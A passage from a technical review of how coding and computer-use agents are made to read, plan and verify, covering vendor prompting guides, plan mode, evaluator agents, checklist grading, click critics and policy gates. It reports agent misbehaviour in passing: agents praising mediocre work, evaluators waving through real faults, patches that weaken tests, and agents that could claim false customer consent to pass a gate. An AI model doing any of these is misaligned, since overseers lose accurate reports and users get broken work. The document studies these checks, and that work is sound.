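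### Why an agent can ignore an instruction

An instruction makes an agent more likely to read before it edits, but doesn't prevent it from editing without reading. The instruction is text in the same context as the user's request, the tool descriptions, the project's rules and the output of every earlier tool call. Anthropic says of a prompt it recommends for agents that handle payments: "The block guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything". In Google's test-first experiment, only 56% of runs touched a test file when the prompt contained the word "must".

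Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (24 July 2026) reports that earlier Claude models sometimes needed an instruction twice and could be more likely to follow one near the end of the context than one at the start. A harness can therefore repeat the instruction during the run. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes reminders that the harness adds after each round of tool results. The model sees only the newest copy, so the reminders don't pile up.

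Instructions can also conflict. In records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic found requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but this took more reasoning. An instruction to read every relevant file can similarly conflict with an instruction to finish quickly.

Better instruction following doesn't remove this problem. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than earlier models but can also be more sensitive to text in files such as AGENTS.md. Conflicting guidance in such a file may cause it to stop early. OpenAI suggests telling the model to name the file and quote the instruction whenever it pauses for this reason. A developer can then find a forgotten line such as "always present a plan first" and delete it.

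### Plan mode

A harness can enforce a planning phase by withholding the editing tools until a person approves the plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes a plan without making changes. The mode ends when the user approves the plan or presses Shift+Tab. Anthropic advises skipping plan mode for small fixes because it adds overhead.

An agent that is only told to plan can write "Step 1: inspect the parser" and then overwrite the parser in its next call. That call fails if the harness withholds the editing tools and also blocks edits through the shell.

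A plan mode doesn't guarantee that the agent looked at the right things. The agent could propose a change to dates.py without discovering the settings file that overrides it. But a person sees the plan while it's still easy to correct, and someone who knows the project might ask about the settings. A user who approves every plan after a glance waits longer and gets little protection.

Withholding tools can also stop a model from using its earlier reasoning. Anthropic warns that this happens with its newest models if a harness rebuilds the tool list mid-conversation. A harness could avoid the problem by leaving the list unchanged and, like a read gate, returning an error when the agent tries to edit during planning.

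OpenAI's suggested prompt for GPT-6 tells the model to complete all the reversible work before asking the user to approve "a concrete, reviewable result", rather than stop at "proposing a plan". For a bug fix in a separate copy of the project, this seems better than approving a plan, because the user can review the actual change and its test results. Plan mode makes more sense when the wrong approach would waste hours of work, or when the agent's actions are hard to undo.

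### From more planning to less

OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, from April 2025, recommended reminding agents to keep going until they had solved the problem, to use tools instead of guessing about files, and to plan before each tool call. OpenAI reported that the three reminders together raised its internal SWE-bench Verified score by "close to 20%", and that explicit planning raised the pass rate by 4%.

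These are the clearest figures in any of the guides, but it is unclear whether the 20% gain is relative or in percentage points. GPT-4.1 resolved 55% of the tasks in OpenAI's harness, so its score without the reminders was about 46% if the gain is relative, or about 35% if it is in percentage points. Planning accounts for only a small part of the gain, so most of it seems to have come from the reminders to persist and use tools.

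GPT-4.1 didn't reason before answering, which may be why telling it to plan in its visible output helped. OpenAI's later advice fits this explanation, since the instruction to plan extensively that The Decoder quotes was meant for GPT-5.1 in its "none" mode, which uses no reasoning tokens.

Asking for more investigation backfired with GPT-5, a reasoning model. *GPT-5 prompting guide* (Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson, 7 August 2025) discusses a prompt used by the code editor Cursor, which had told earlier models to be "THOROUGH when gathering information" and to get the full picture before replying. GPT-5 already gathered context readily, and on small tasks the instruction made it search repeatedly for information it already had. Cursor softened the wording. This is one company's experience, with no published comparison of success rates.

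Anthropic's advice changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. *Official Claude Prompting*, from a newsletter by prosperinai, warns that Claude Opus 4.5 might propose solutions without reading the files, and recommends the line "ALWAYS read and understand relevant files before proposing code edits". For Opus 4.6, Anthropic warns that the model explores more before acting than its predecessors did, especially at higher effort settings, and advises developers to remove instructions that tell it to use a tool whenever it is in doubt.

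That description seems to conflict with Laurenzo's audit, in which file reads per edit fell sharply in the weeks after Opus 4.6's release. Both could be true if the model explored a lot at the start of a job and then made many edits without looking again. Anthropic gives no measurements that would settle the question.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends short prompts that describe the desired outcome rather than every step. For coding agents, OpenAI still advises stating tests and acceptance criteria explicitly. So a developer might delete "first search the repository, then write a plan, then open each file" but keep "03/04/2026 must give 3 April, and the existing tests must pass".

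### What the current guides recommend

The newest guides tailor their advice to particular models:

| Model | Habit the vendor reports | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Verifies its own work without being told | Remove instructions to verify or double-check |
| Claude Fable 5 | Can overplan when a task is ambiguous | "When you have enough information to act, act" |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | At low effort, searches less and answers from memory more often | Raise the effort, or tell it to search for names it may not know well |
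| GPT-6 Astra | Tests more broadly than small tasks require | Repeat tests only after new changes, failures or unresolved concerns |

For long runs with Fable 5, Anthropic also recommends telling the model to check its work at set intervals, using subagents (separate agents that the main one starts). For Opus 5, it says to delete the instruction "use a subagent to verify". A developer who switches between the two may have to reverse that part of the prompt, even though both models belong to the same generation.

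Anthropic's general guide still recommends asking Claude to verify its answer before finishing, except with Opus 5, and reports that this reliably catches errors, especially in coding and mathematics. It also still includes the block telling Claude never to speculate about code it hasn't opened. The trend is therefore towards fewer blanket orders and towards instructions aimed at each model's weaknesses.

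One instruction for Fable 5 and 5.1 covers actions other than editing files. Before the agent restarts a service, deletes something or changes a configuration, it should check that the evidence supports "that specific action", because a familiar error message may have a different cause this time. For instance, if the booking site is down and a restart fixed it last time, the agent should still check whether the disk is full before restarting the server.

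### How much of the advice Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 and reported "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". That result is better evidence than an engineer's impression, but Anthropic doesn't name the evaluations or give the scores. As with the other null results on coding benchmarks, a small loss might not have been detectable.

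The deletion also doesn't show that instructions about verification are useless. Anthropic moved its guidance on verification and code review into skills, which are sets of instructions that the agent loads when it needs them, so the guidance was still available. Anthropic reports one result for the whole deletion, so some of the removed sentences could have been helpful and others harmful.

Anthropic claims that removing explicit verification instructions for Opus 5 "reduces wasted tokens with no loss in quality", but again gives no figures. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a system prompt asking for verification helped on average, because the effects of their interventions varied widely between models.

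Fable 5.1 sometimes fixes nearby code or commits more test files than a change warrants. Anthropic found that an instruction to leave out these extras reduced them substantially, with no measurable change in task success. The prompt still lets the model verify its work by any method and discard the scratch scripts, which is useful for a team that wants shorter patches without discouraging inspection.

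OpenAI presents its prompts for GPT-6 as starting points and advises developers to test them on their own model and work. Anthropic gives similar advice about any technique it has measured on a named model. Because the recommendations have changed often, a team should rerun a sample of its own tasks with and without its investigation and planning instructions whenever it changes models. It should record how often the agent reads the relevant file and how often the final result is right.

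### Training the habit into the model

A company that trains its own model can reward careful behaviour instead of asking for it in every prompt. Wu, Zhao and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (October 2026), using a method called Behavioral Self-Rewarding. They trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a reward.

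In the ordinary version, the model attempts each bug eight times, and an attempt earns 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Training depends on how each attempt compares with the other seven:

advantage = reward of this attempt − average reward of the other attempts.

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. An attempt that found the date parser and tested a sensible fix counts the same as one that edited random files.

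Behavioral Self-Rewarding has the model compare pairs of its own failed attempts and pick the one that made better progress, given the actions, their results and the correct patch. Its instructions are to consider whether the agent gathered useful evidence, and to count edits to unviewed files against an attempt. The training program converts these choices into a bonus or penalty of up to 0.15. If the best of eight failures gets the full bonus, its advantage is about 0.17. Even with the bonus, a failed attempt always gets a lower reward than a successful one.

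Wu and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on the test results alone. For Qwen3-14B on SWE-bench Verified, with 1,500 runs for each method, they found:

| | Ordinary training | With self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed a relevant file before the first edit | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| Post-edit test rate | 30.1% | 31.1% |
| Average number of searches | 4.74 | 4.06 |
| Tasks resolved after 270 training steps | 31.0% | 33.2% |

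Here a relevant file is one connected with the reference fix, so this measure is stricter than whether the agent had read whatever file it edited. But the increase of 1.5 percentage points is only about 22 more runs out of 1,500, which would be within ordinary sampling error if the runs were independent.

The resolution rate rose by 2.2 points, or about 33 runs, which is more than the increase in runs that viewed a relevant file before the first edit. Even if all of those additional runs succeeded, they couldn't account for the whole gain. The bonus may also have taught the model to choose better edits or to follow up its searches more often.

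There is some evidence that the model's judgements mattered. With random bonuses of the same size, it resolved 30.9% of tasks, no better than with ordinary training. The larger Qwen3-32B improved too, from 34.4% to 35.5%. However, the reported variation comes from repeated evaluations of the trained models, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Self-rewarding also increased Qwen3-14B's training time by about 20%.

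A prompt can change behaviour far more than this. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for test files, its behaviour changed much more, but it didn't resolve more tasks. Training changed the measured habits much less but came with a modest gain in results. The models and habits were different, so this comparison can't show which approach is better in general.

Training has the advantage that the habit doesn't depend on an instruction that may conflict with others in the context. But most developers rent their models and can't retrain them, and a trained habit can be excessive. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra check their work without being asked, and their makers now publish instructions for making them check less.

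## A separate agent that checks finished work

An agent that checks its own work usually relies on the same understanding of the request that it had when it did the work. If it took the booking customer's complaint to be about wording, it will check the wording. Some harnesses therefore pass the finished work to a second agent, which either approves it or sends it back with a list of faults. Zhang and colleagues prefer this to making an agent recheck its own work.

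### What a second agent adds

Suppose an agent reports that it has fixed the date parser, and a second agent reviews the work. The reviewer starts with a fresh context, without the first agent's forty turns of argument that the format string was to blame. It is also instructed to find faults in the repair rather than to finish it. It may also be able to collect evidence that the first agent never had, for example by opening the running booking site, entering 03/04/2026 and checking which month appears on the confirmation.

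A reviewer that starts with a fresh context also lacks information from earlier in the conversation. If the user said early on that American invoices must keep the month first, the reviewer needs that instruction, or it may reject a correct patch.

When both agents are the same model, they are likely to misread an ambiguous bug report in the same way, even if the second agent starts in a new conversation. Similarly, in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, an agent's own test and fix tended to go wrong together.

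Anthropic reports that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person can see that it is mediocre. It found that a separate evaluator also tends to be lenient towards a model's output, but that making the evaluator sceptical was much easier than making a builder critical of its own work.

Even a sceptical reviewer can fail if it lacks the relevant evidence. Anthropic says the bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning on every turn got past several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and an automated verification step. The company later reran its Code Review tool on the changes that introduced the bug, this time including the other repositories needed to understand them. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, but it suggests that a reviewer needs a strong enough model as well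 as the right files.

### Reading the patch or running the program

A verifier can check work by reading it or by running it. One that only reads might approve a sensible change to dates.py because it never opened the settings file that overrides it. One that runs the program would see it output 4 March, whatever the cause. But running the program tests only the cases the verifier tries, whereas reading the code may show that two-digit years will fail.

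An agent can judge a patch fairly accurately by reading it without running it. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) reports 93% accuracy on real patches, using a method that makes the model reason in a structured, semi-formal way.

Running code can be much cheaper than having a model reason about it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) presents FALCON, which checks security-critical code by executing it. On a benchmark of 119 tasks, FALCON's fixed rules gave the right verdict on 97.54% of test inputs, and adding a model as judge raised this to 98.68%. With GPT-5.2, the complete check cost $0.085 per example, compared with $1.227 when the model judged the source code. The researchers supplied inputs with known verdicts, so the accuracy figures measure how well FALCON interprets a run, not how well it finds an input that exposes a flaw.

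A reviewer can run tests and still be wrong. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models carried out 21,800 code reviews. The reviewers' own tests ran and exercised the code in 94–98% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changed no rate by more than two points. Tests that failed to run therefore can't explain most of the reviewers' mistakes. This doesn't show that the tests were useless, because leaving out so few reviews could hardly have changed the rates much.

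### Anthropic's planner, builder and evaluator

In *Harness design for long-running application development*, an engineering post from 2026, Anthropic describes a harness in which three agents build a web application. The planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification. It avoids detailed technical decisions because a mistake there would carry over into everything built later. The builder, which Anthropic calls the generator, then works in sprints, adding one feature at a time and checking its own work before handing it over.

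The evaluator tests the running application through Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser. It clicks through the pages as a user would and checks the server's responses and the database's contents. It then grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed minimum, the sprint fails and the builder gets detailed feedback.

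Before each sprint, the builder proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a contract. For the booking program, the contract might require that entering 03/04/2026 produce a booking for 3 April. Agreeing on this in advance keeps the builder from changing the standard to fit its code, though both agents could still agree on a wrong date.

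Anthropic tried the harness with Claude Opus 4.5 on a request for a program for making retro video games, and gave the same request to a single agent:

| | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Planner, builder and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 |

The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games didn't work. Characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls, because the code that defined them wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game. The full harness produced a playable game, although a character could overlap with a platform and one level had a wall too high to jump.

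The evaluator's reports were specific. The contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria, one of which was that users could fill a rectangle by dragging the mouse. The evaluator found that the tool placed tiles only at the two ends of the drag, because the fill function did not run properly when the user released the button. It also found that the Delete key did nothing, because its code required two variables to be set and clicking an object set only one. In both reports, the evaluator gave the builder a symptom from the running program and its cause in the source code, which was more useful than either alone.

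This comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. The planner had turned the one-sentence request into 16 features over ten sprints, so the two builders were attempting different programs. Anthropic also reports only one run of each, and the engineer who designed the harness judged both by hand. A better control would give a single agent the same specification and let it keep working until it had spent $200.

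The evaluator also needed a lot of adjustment. Anthropic writes that "Out of the box, Claude is a poor QA agent". In early runs it found real faults, reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that differed from their own and changed the prompt. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this, and the evaluator still missed bugs in features that took several steps to reach.

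An evaluator can shape the work in unintended ways. Anthropic had earlier used a builder and an evaluator to design web pages, with 5 to 15 rounds of feedback per design. A phrase about "museum quality" in the grading criteria made the designs look more alike. Scores generally rose before levelling off, but the engineer often preferred a middle version to the last one. A harness that runs many rounds should therefore keep the earlier versions so a person can go back to one.

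### What changed with a stronger model

Anthropic built parts of its harness around weaknesses of particular models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early when it estimated that it was nearing the end of its context, so an earlier harness periodically started a fresh agent with written notes. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and Anthropic dropped the restarts.

When Opus 4.6 arrived, Anthropic removed the sprints as well and had the evaluator test the application after the builder finished a whole version. It kept the planner because, without one, the builder started coding immediately and produced an application with fewer features. The engineer removed one part at a time, because an earlier attempt to cut many parts together had made the results worse without showing which part mattered.

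The simplified harness then built a music production program that runs in the browser:

| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |
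| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The three evaluations cost $10.39, or 8% of the total, and the rework they prompted cost another $42.77. If Anthropic had accepted the first build, it would have paid $71.54 and waited about two hours and twelve minutes. The evaluations and rework therefore added 74% to the bill.

The evaluator found substantial gaps. In the first version, users could not drag audio clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no control panels. In the second, the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound from the microphone. But Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could not judge whether the music sounded good.

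The model and the requested program also changed, so the drop from $200 to $124.70 doesn't measure how much the simplification saved. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the model can't do a task reliably alone. Opus 4.6 handled many tasks that had previously needed a check, and for those the evaluator was overhead.

### Grading patches against a checklist

A verifier can also inspect the project before it sees any patch. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore a code repository and write a checklist for the fix. A model then graded patches against the checklist without running any code.

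The checklist covers four things: whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether they meet the request, whether they avoid cheating such as weakening tests, and whether the code should run correctly. For the date bug, one item might require the parser to honour the date format in the settings file. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3, and the grader gives it 1 if the patch satisfies it and 0 if not. The score is

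score = sum of the weights of the satisfied items ÷ sum of all the weights.

If a patch satisfies two items of weight 3 and fails one of weight 2, it scores 6/8, or 0.75.

Raghavendra and colleagues had two open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, each make 16 attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklists, and GPT-5 with low reasoning effort did the grading. For each task, the researchers submitted the patch with the highest score. They compared this with other ways of choosing:

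| How the patch was chosen | Resolved, Qwen3-32B | Resolved, Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other attempts | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| By running tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Most similar to a fix that an agent wrote | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| By a model's direct judgement of the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By the checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| With the benchmark's own tests (the upper limit) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

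The checklist beat the next best method by 3.5 and 4.0 points, or about 18 and 20 of the 500 tasks. Picking the most typical patch added 10.6 and 8.0 points over random choice, so much of the gain doesn't require a sophisticated verifier.

The checklist also did better than running an agent's own tests. Such tests have to work in the project's environment, and they can't distinguish between two patches that both pass, while a checklist gives those patches different scores if one handles more cases. Raghavendra and colleagues got better results by combining tests and checklists than with either alone.

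The grading ran no code, but the method depended on inspecting the repository. When Sonnet 4.5 had to write the checklists from the bug reports alone, the resolution rate fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's patches and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder's. Searching the repository first lets the model name the class and file to change in a checklist item, where it might otherwise write only "the file that handles keyboard markup".

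The model that writes the checklist matters more. For Qwen3-Coder's patches, checklists from Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro raised the resolution rate to about 54%. Qwen3-Coder's own checklists raised it to about 45%, only some five points above random choice. This could be because the model misses the same problems when it writes a checklist as when it writes a fix, or because it is weaker.

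A developer with access to a stronger model could have it write the fix. Opus 4.5 resolved 74.4% of these tasks in Chen and colleagues' baseline runs, more than either Qwen model could resolve even if the best of its 16 attempts were always chosen. The checklist is more useful when a developer has to use a small model, or as a source of rewards for training one. It cost $0.293 per task to write and apply, compared with $0.515 for the generated tests, but neither figure includes the 16 attempts.

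### Choosing the best patch and stopping a bad one

Choosing the best of 16 patches is easier than deciding whether to accept a single one. Suppose the checklist gives a correct patch 0.95 and two wrong ones 0.90 and 0.85. The correct patch has the highest score, so the harness picks it. But if the harness has only one of the wrong patches and accepts anything above 0.7, it accepts that patch. A grader that scores every patch too high by the same amount can still rank them perfectly, but its inflated scores may put wrong patches above the acceptance threshold.

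For Qwen3-32B, all 16 attempts were wrong on 48.6% of the tasks. A method that always picks the highest-scoring attempt will submit a wrong patch on each of those tasks, and a gate would have to reject all 16 attempts to prevent that.

Results from Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that a score threshold would be hard to set. A randomly chosen correct patch from Qwen3-32B outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one 88.6% of the time, which is good for ranking. But the human developers' fixes averaged only 0.82 on Sonnet 4.5's checklists, partly because the checklists were too specific about where to make the edits. A strict threshold would therefore reject many correct fixes.

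The researchers also looked at patches that passed the benchmark's tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 classified 54% of the checklist's objections to these patches as useful, such as those noting that a patch missed the root cause or an unusual case. It classified the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or mistaken. If a harness sent all these objections back to the builder, nearly half would give it little useful to fix.

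The experiment also doesn't show that a checklist could stop a harmful command. A harness can generate 16 patches and discard 15, wasting only the tokens used to generate them, but it can't run 16 versions of a payment and keep the best. A critic that checks single actions has to judge each one before it happens.

### The arithmetic of a fallible verifier

Suppose a builder produces 100 patches, of which 70 are correct. A verifier catches 80% of the bad patches and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. It accepts 63 good patches and 6 bad ones, so 91% of the accepted patches are correct. It also sends 7 good patches back for unnecessary rework.

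In general, if *p* is the share of patches that are correct, *c* the share of bad patches the verifier catches and *r* the share of good patches it rejects, then

share correct among accepted patches = *p*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)].

The same verifier has quite different effects on weak and strong builders:

| Correct patches out of 100 | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Share of accepted that are correct | Good rejected | Bad rejected |
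|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 14 | 66% | 3 | 56 |
| 70 | 63 | 6 | 91% | 7 | 24 |
| 90 | 81 | 2 | 98% | 9 | 8 |

With the strongest builder, more than half of the verifier's rejections are mistakes. This helps explain why Anthropic's evaluator became overhead on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do alone. However, a stronger model may also make a better verifier.

Rejecting a patch doesn't repair it, so the result also depends on what the builder does next. In the example with 70 correct patches out of 100, the verifier wrongly rejects 7, which leaves 63 good patches accepted. If the builder then repairs 12 of the 24 rejected bad patches and leaves the 7 good ones unchanged, 82 of the 100 end up correct. If it repairs only 5 and breaks all 7 good ones by trying to fix faults that don't exist, 68 end up correct, fewer than the 70 without a verifier.

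Adding a second verifier with the same error rates would cut the accepted bad patches from 6 to about 1 if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If both verifiers made the same mistakes, all 6 would still be accepted. Repeated submissions also weaken the check. A bad patch resubmitted with only cosmetic changes has a 20% chance of approval each time, so if the verdicts are independent, it has a 49% chance of being approved within three attempts.

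Catching 80% of bad work may be optimistic. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents with separate roles, compared verifiers' verdicts with an automatic grader in 1,083 runs. The verifiers accepted 49.4% of the incomplete work and rejected 6.6% of the valid work. The rate of wrong acceptances ranged from 36% to 77%, depending on which company's model did the checking. Another 942 runs produced no verdict because of harness errors, timeouts or verifiers that did not finish.

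At TeamBench's average rates, about 65 correct and 15 incorrect patches from the original 100 would pass. Just over 81% of the accepted patches would be correct, compared with 70% before the check.

Average rates can also hide a broken verifier. For *VerifierBench* (2026), models wrote programs to verify agents' work. For each model, 87.9–96.0% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every submission for their task, right or wrong. So the seven good patches in the example may all belong to tasks whose verifier rejects everything, and reworking them would not help. If the harness has an example of correct work, it can run the verifier on that example before relying on its verdicts.

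### Claude Code's checks on request

On 19 July 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that the agent no longer runs the /verify and /code-review skills on its own. Users have to invoke them by name. The skills themselves stayed the same, according to Hingel (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Code v2.1.215*.

According to Anthropic, /verify builds and runs the user's application to confirm that a change works, rather than relying on tests or type checks. The other skill, /code-review, checks the current changes for bugs. Three days after the July change, Anthropic moved /code-review into a background subagent with its own context, so it now starts fresh, as a separate reviewer needs to.

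Neither the official changelog nor the weekly digest for 20–24 July gives a reason for making the checks manual. In the digest, Anthropic (2026) confirms the change and adds that it also applies to the /deep-research skill. Hingel, who writes for Augment Code, a company with its own coding agent, suggests two plausible reasons: the cost of extra turns, and reviews that start at the wrong moment, such as halfway through renaming a module. The release also came five days before Opus 5, which Anthropic says verifies its work without being told, so Anthropic may have wanted to avoid checking everything twice.

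Anthropic continued to support verification in *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026), published on 22 July. The guide recommends trying /verify and describes how members of the Claude Code team run a bug review, a clean-up and an end-to-end check one after another. It suggests running occasional checks by hand, such as a security scan before a commit. For checks that developers run after every change, Anthropic advises writing them into the skill that produces the work, or having one skill call the next. It warns that such chains can use more tokens and advises testing them before a whole team adopts them.

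## Checks on single actions in graphical interfaces and business tools

A harness can discard a bad patch, but some actions take effect at once. Suppose an agent operates the booking company's staff website, and a customer wants to cancel a booking for 3 April. The page lists bookings for 4 March and 3 April, each with its own Cancel button. If the agent clicks the wrong button, the site cancels the 4 March booking and may email the customer a second later. No test suite covers that click, so the check has to happen before the agent clicks.

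### Judging a click before it runs

An agent that works through a graphical interface usually receives a screenshot and responds with an action, such as a click at specified pixel coordinates. *Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan et al., 2025) introduced GUI-Critic-R1, a model that reviews each action before the harness carries it out. The paper focuses mainly on mistakes that the agent can't undo, such as deletions and payments.

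Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, present a newer critic, HiViG, and compare it with GUI-Critic-R1. Each step with HiViG goes like this:

1. The critic compares the screenshots from before and after the last action, and updates a short summary of what the agent has achieved.
2. The agent reads the summary and proposes an action.
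3. The harness marks the proposed coordinates on the screenshot.
4. The critic identifies what is under the mark, predicts what the action will do and judges whether that helps with the task.
5. If the critic approves, the harness performs the action. Otherwise the critic explains the error and the agent proposes a new action.

The mark is there because an agent can describe the right action but choose the wrong place on the screen. It might write "cancel the booking for 3 April" but give the coordinates of the button one row up. A critic that relied on the description would approve the click. When Lee and colleagues trained their critic without the mark, the success rate on web tasks fell from 25.3% to 20.8%.

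The harness allows two proposals but only one critique per step, so the critic can prompt a revision, but the revised action runs unchecked. For a payment or a deletion, it would be safer to check the second proposal too and, if the critic still objects, ask a person.

The table shows success rates for two agents, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL-32B and Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

| | Web | Phone | Windows desktop | Average |
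|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B alone | 13.0% | 44.2% | 35.7% | 31.0% |
| with GUI-Critic-R1 | 13.6% | 49.3% | 34.4% | 32.4% |
| with HiViG | 25.3% | 51.5% | 38.0% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 30.5% | 58.0% | 35.8% | 41.4% |
| with GUI-Critic-R1 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| with HiViG | 45.5% | 61.6% | 44.2% | 50.4% |

GUI-Critic-R1 helped the weaker agent slightly but lowered the stronger one's score by 5.3 points. Its developers trained it for phone interfaces, which fits its good result there with Qwen, but it lowered Gemini's score on phones too.

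The summary alone produced most of HiViG's gain on web tasks, raising Qwen's score from 13.5% to 23.4% and Gemini's from 30.0% to 42.9%. Judging each action as well added another 1.9 and 2.6 points. (The baselines differ slightly from those in the table.) Judging actions without the summary raised the scores by 7.9 and 5.1 points, so the two parts seem to prevent many of the same failures. *Don't Act Blindly*, by Zhang, Xue and colleagues, describes a common one: agents often carry on without checking whether their last action worked, although a slow network or a late-loading page may have stopped it from taking effect. The summary catches this because it requires the critic to look at what changed.

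### Delay and wrong verdicts

On web tasks with Qwen, an average step took 8.2 seconds without a critic, 14.8 with GUI-Critic-R1, 17.4 with HiViG and 11.5 with the summary alone. Over a web task of 15 steps, the maximum in this test, HiViG would add 138 seconds and the summary alone about 50. *GAIA* (2026) faults critics like GUI-Critic-R1 for the delay caused by their long reasoning. It also argues that critics trained on artificial errors don't learn to recognise real ones. This second objection applies partly to HiViG, since Lee and colleagues made their examples of bad actions by having a model alter good ones.

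The delay itself can cause errors. *NaturalGAIA* (2025) found that phone screens sometimes change while the model is thinking, for instance when a pop-up appears, so even a precise click is aimed at a screen that is no longer there. This is another stale read, and a critic that adds seven to nine seconds makes it more likely. A harness could take a new screenshot just before the click and cancel the action if the area around the target has changed.

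A critic that is usually right can still interfere often. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes a critic, modelled on Wanyan's, that agreed with human experts on 88.7% of 200 steps. If its mistakes were independent, a 15-step task would have an 83% chance of at least one wrong verdict. As with verifiers of finished work, a larger share of a critic's objections will be mistaken when the agent is strong, which may partly explain why Gemini did worse with GUI-Critic-R1.

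### A pause before the tool call

Many business agents look up orders or cancel bookings by calling tools instead of using a graphical interface, and they have to follow the company's written policy. *τ-bench* (2024) tests this with two imaginary businesses, a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has databases, tools and a policy document.

In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool on this benchmark. The tool gives the model a place to write, between two tool calls, about whether it has all the information it needs. It doesn't look anything up or change anything, but it may lead the agent to notice that it needs to look something up. For example, before cancelling a booking, the agent might list the refund rules and realise that it hasn't checked when the customer booked.

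On the airline tasks, the success rate rose from 37.0% to 57.0% when Anthropic combined the tool with a prompt containing worked examples of reasoning about airline requests. Without that prompt, the tool improved the score much less and did about as well as extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it starts its response. Anthropic didn't test the prompt without the tool, so the examples may account for most of the improvement. On the easier retail tasks, the tool alone raised the score from 78.3% to 81.2%.

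Anthropic originally advised using the tool for long chains of calls, detailed policies and decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. It found no benefit for single calls or simple instructions. In a later note at the top of the same page, Anthropic recommends extended thinking instead in most cases, because that feature has improved. A developer with a newer Claude model probably doesn't need the tool, but worked examples for a difficult policy might still be worth testing.

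### Turning a written policy into a gate

An agent that thinks before acting can still break the rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) converts the policy into a gate that blocks a tool call until the policy's conditions for that call are met. For example, a shop's agent can't change an order until a lookup has identified the customer. The gate counts only tool results and the customer's own messages as evidence, so the agent can't get past it by writing that the customer has agreed. A blocked call returns an error that quotes the relevant sentence of the policy.

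To make the rules, a language model reads the policy five times and proposes conditions from a list a person prepared. Ordinary code then repairs or rejects rules that can't work, and keeps those that most of the readings produced. Without repair, the rule drawn from the sentence about identifying the customer first would have blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two lookup tools that identify the customer. In a test without any of these safeguards, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked.

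Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with Google's open model Gemma 4 26B as the agent. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules:

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that change data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a rule | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
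| Same, if one "yes" may cover several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Tasks completed successfully | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The most common violation was changing something without asking the customer to confirm. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two rules that were missing from the compiled set.

Neither change in the last row is statistically significant, but the airline agent did become more consistent. The benchmark measures this with pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, then

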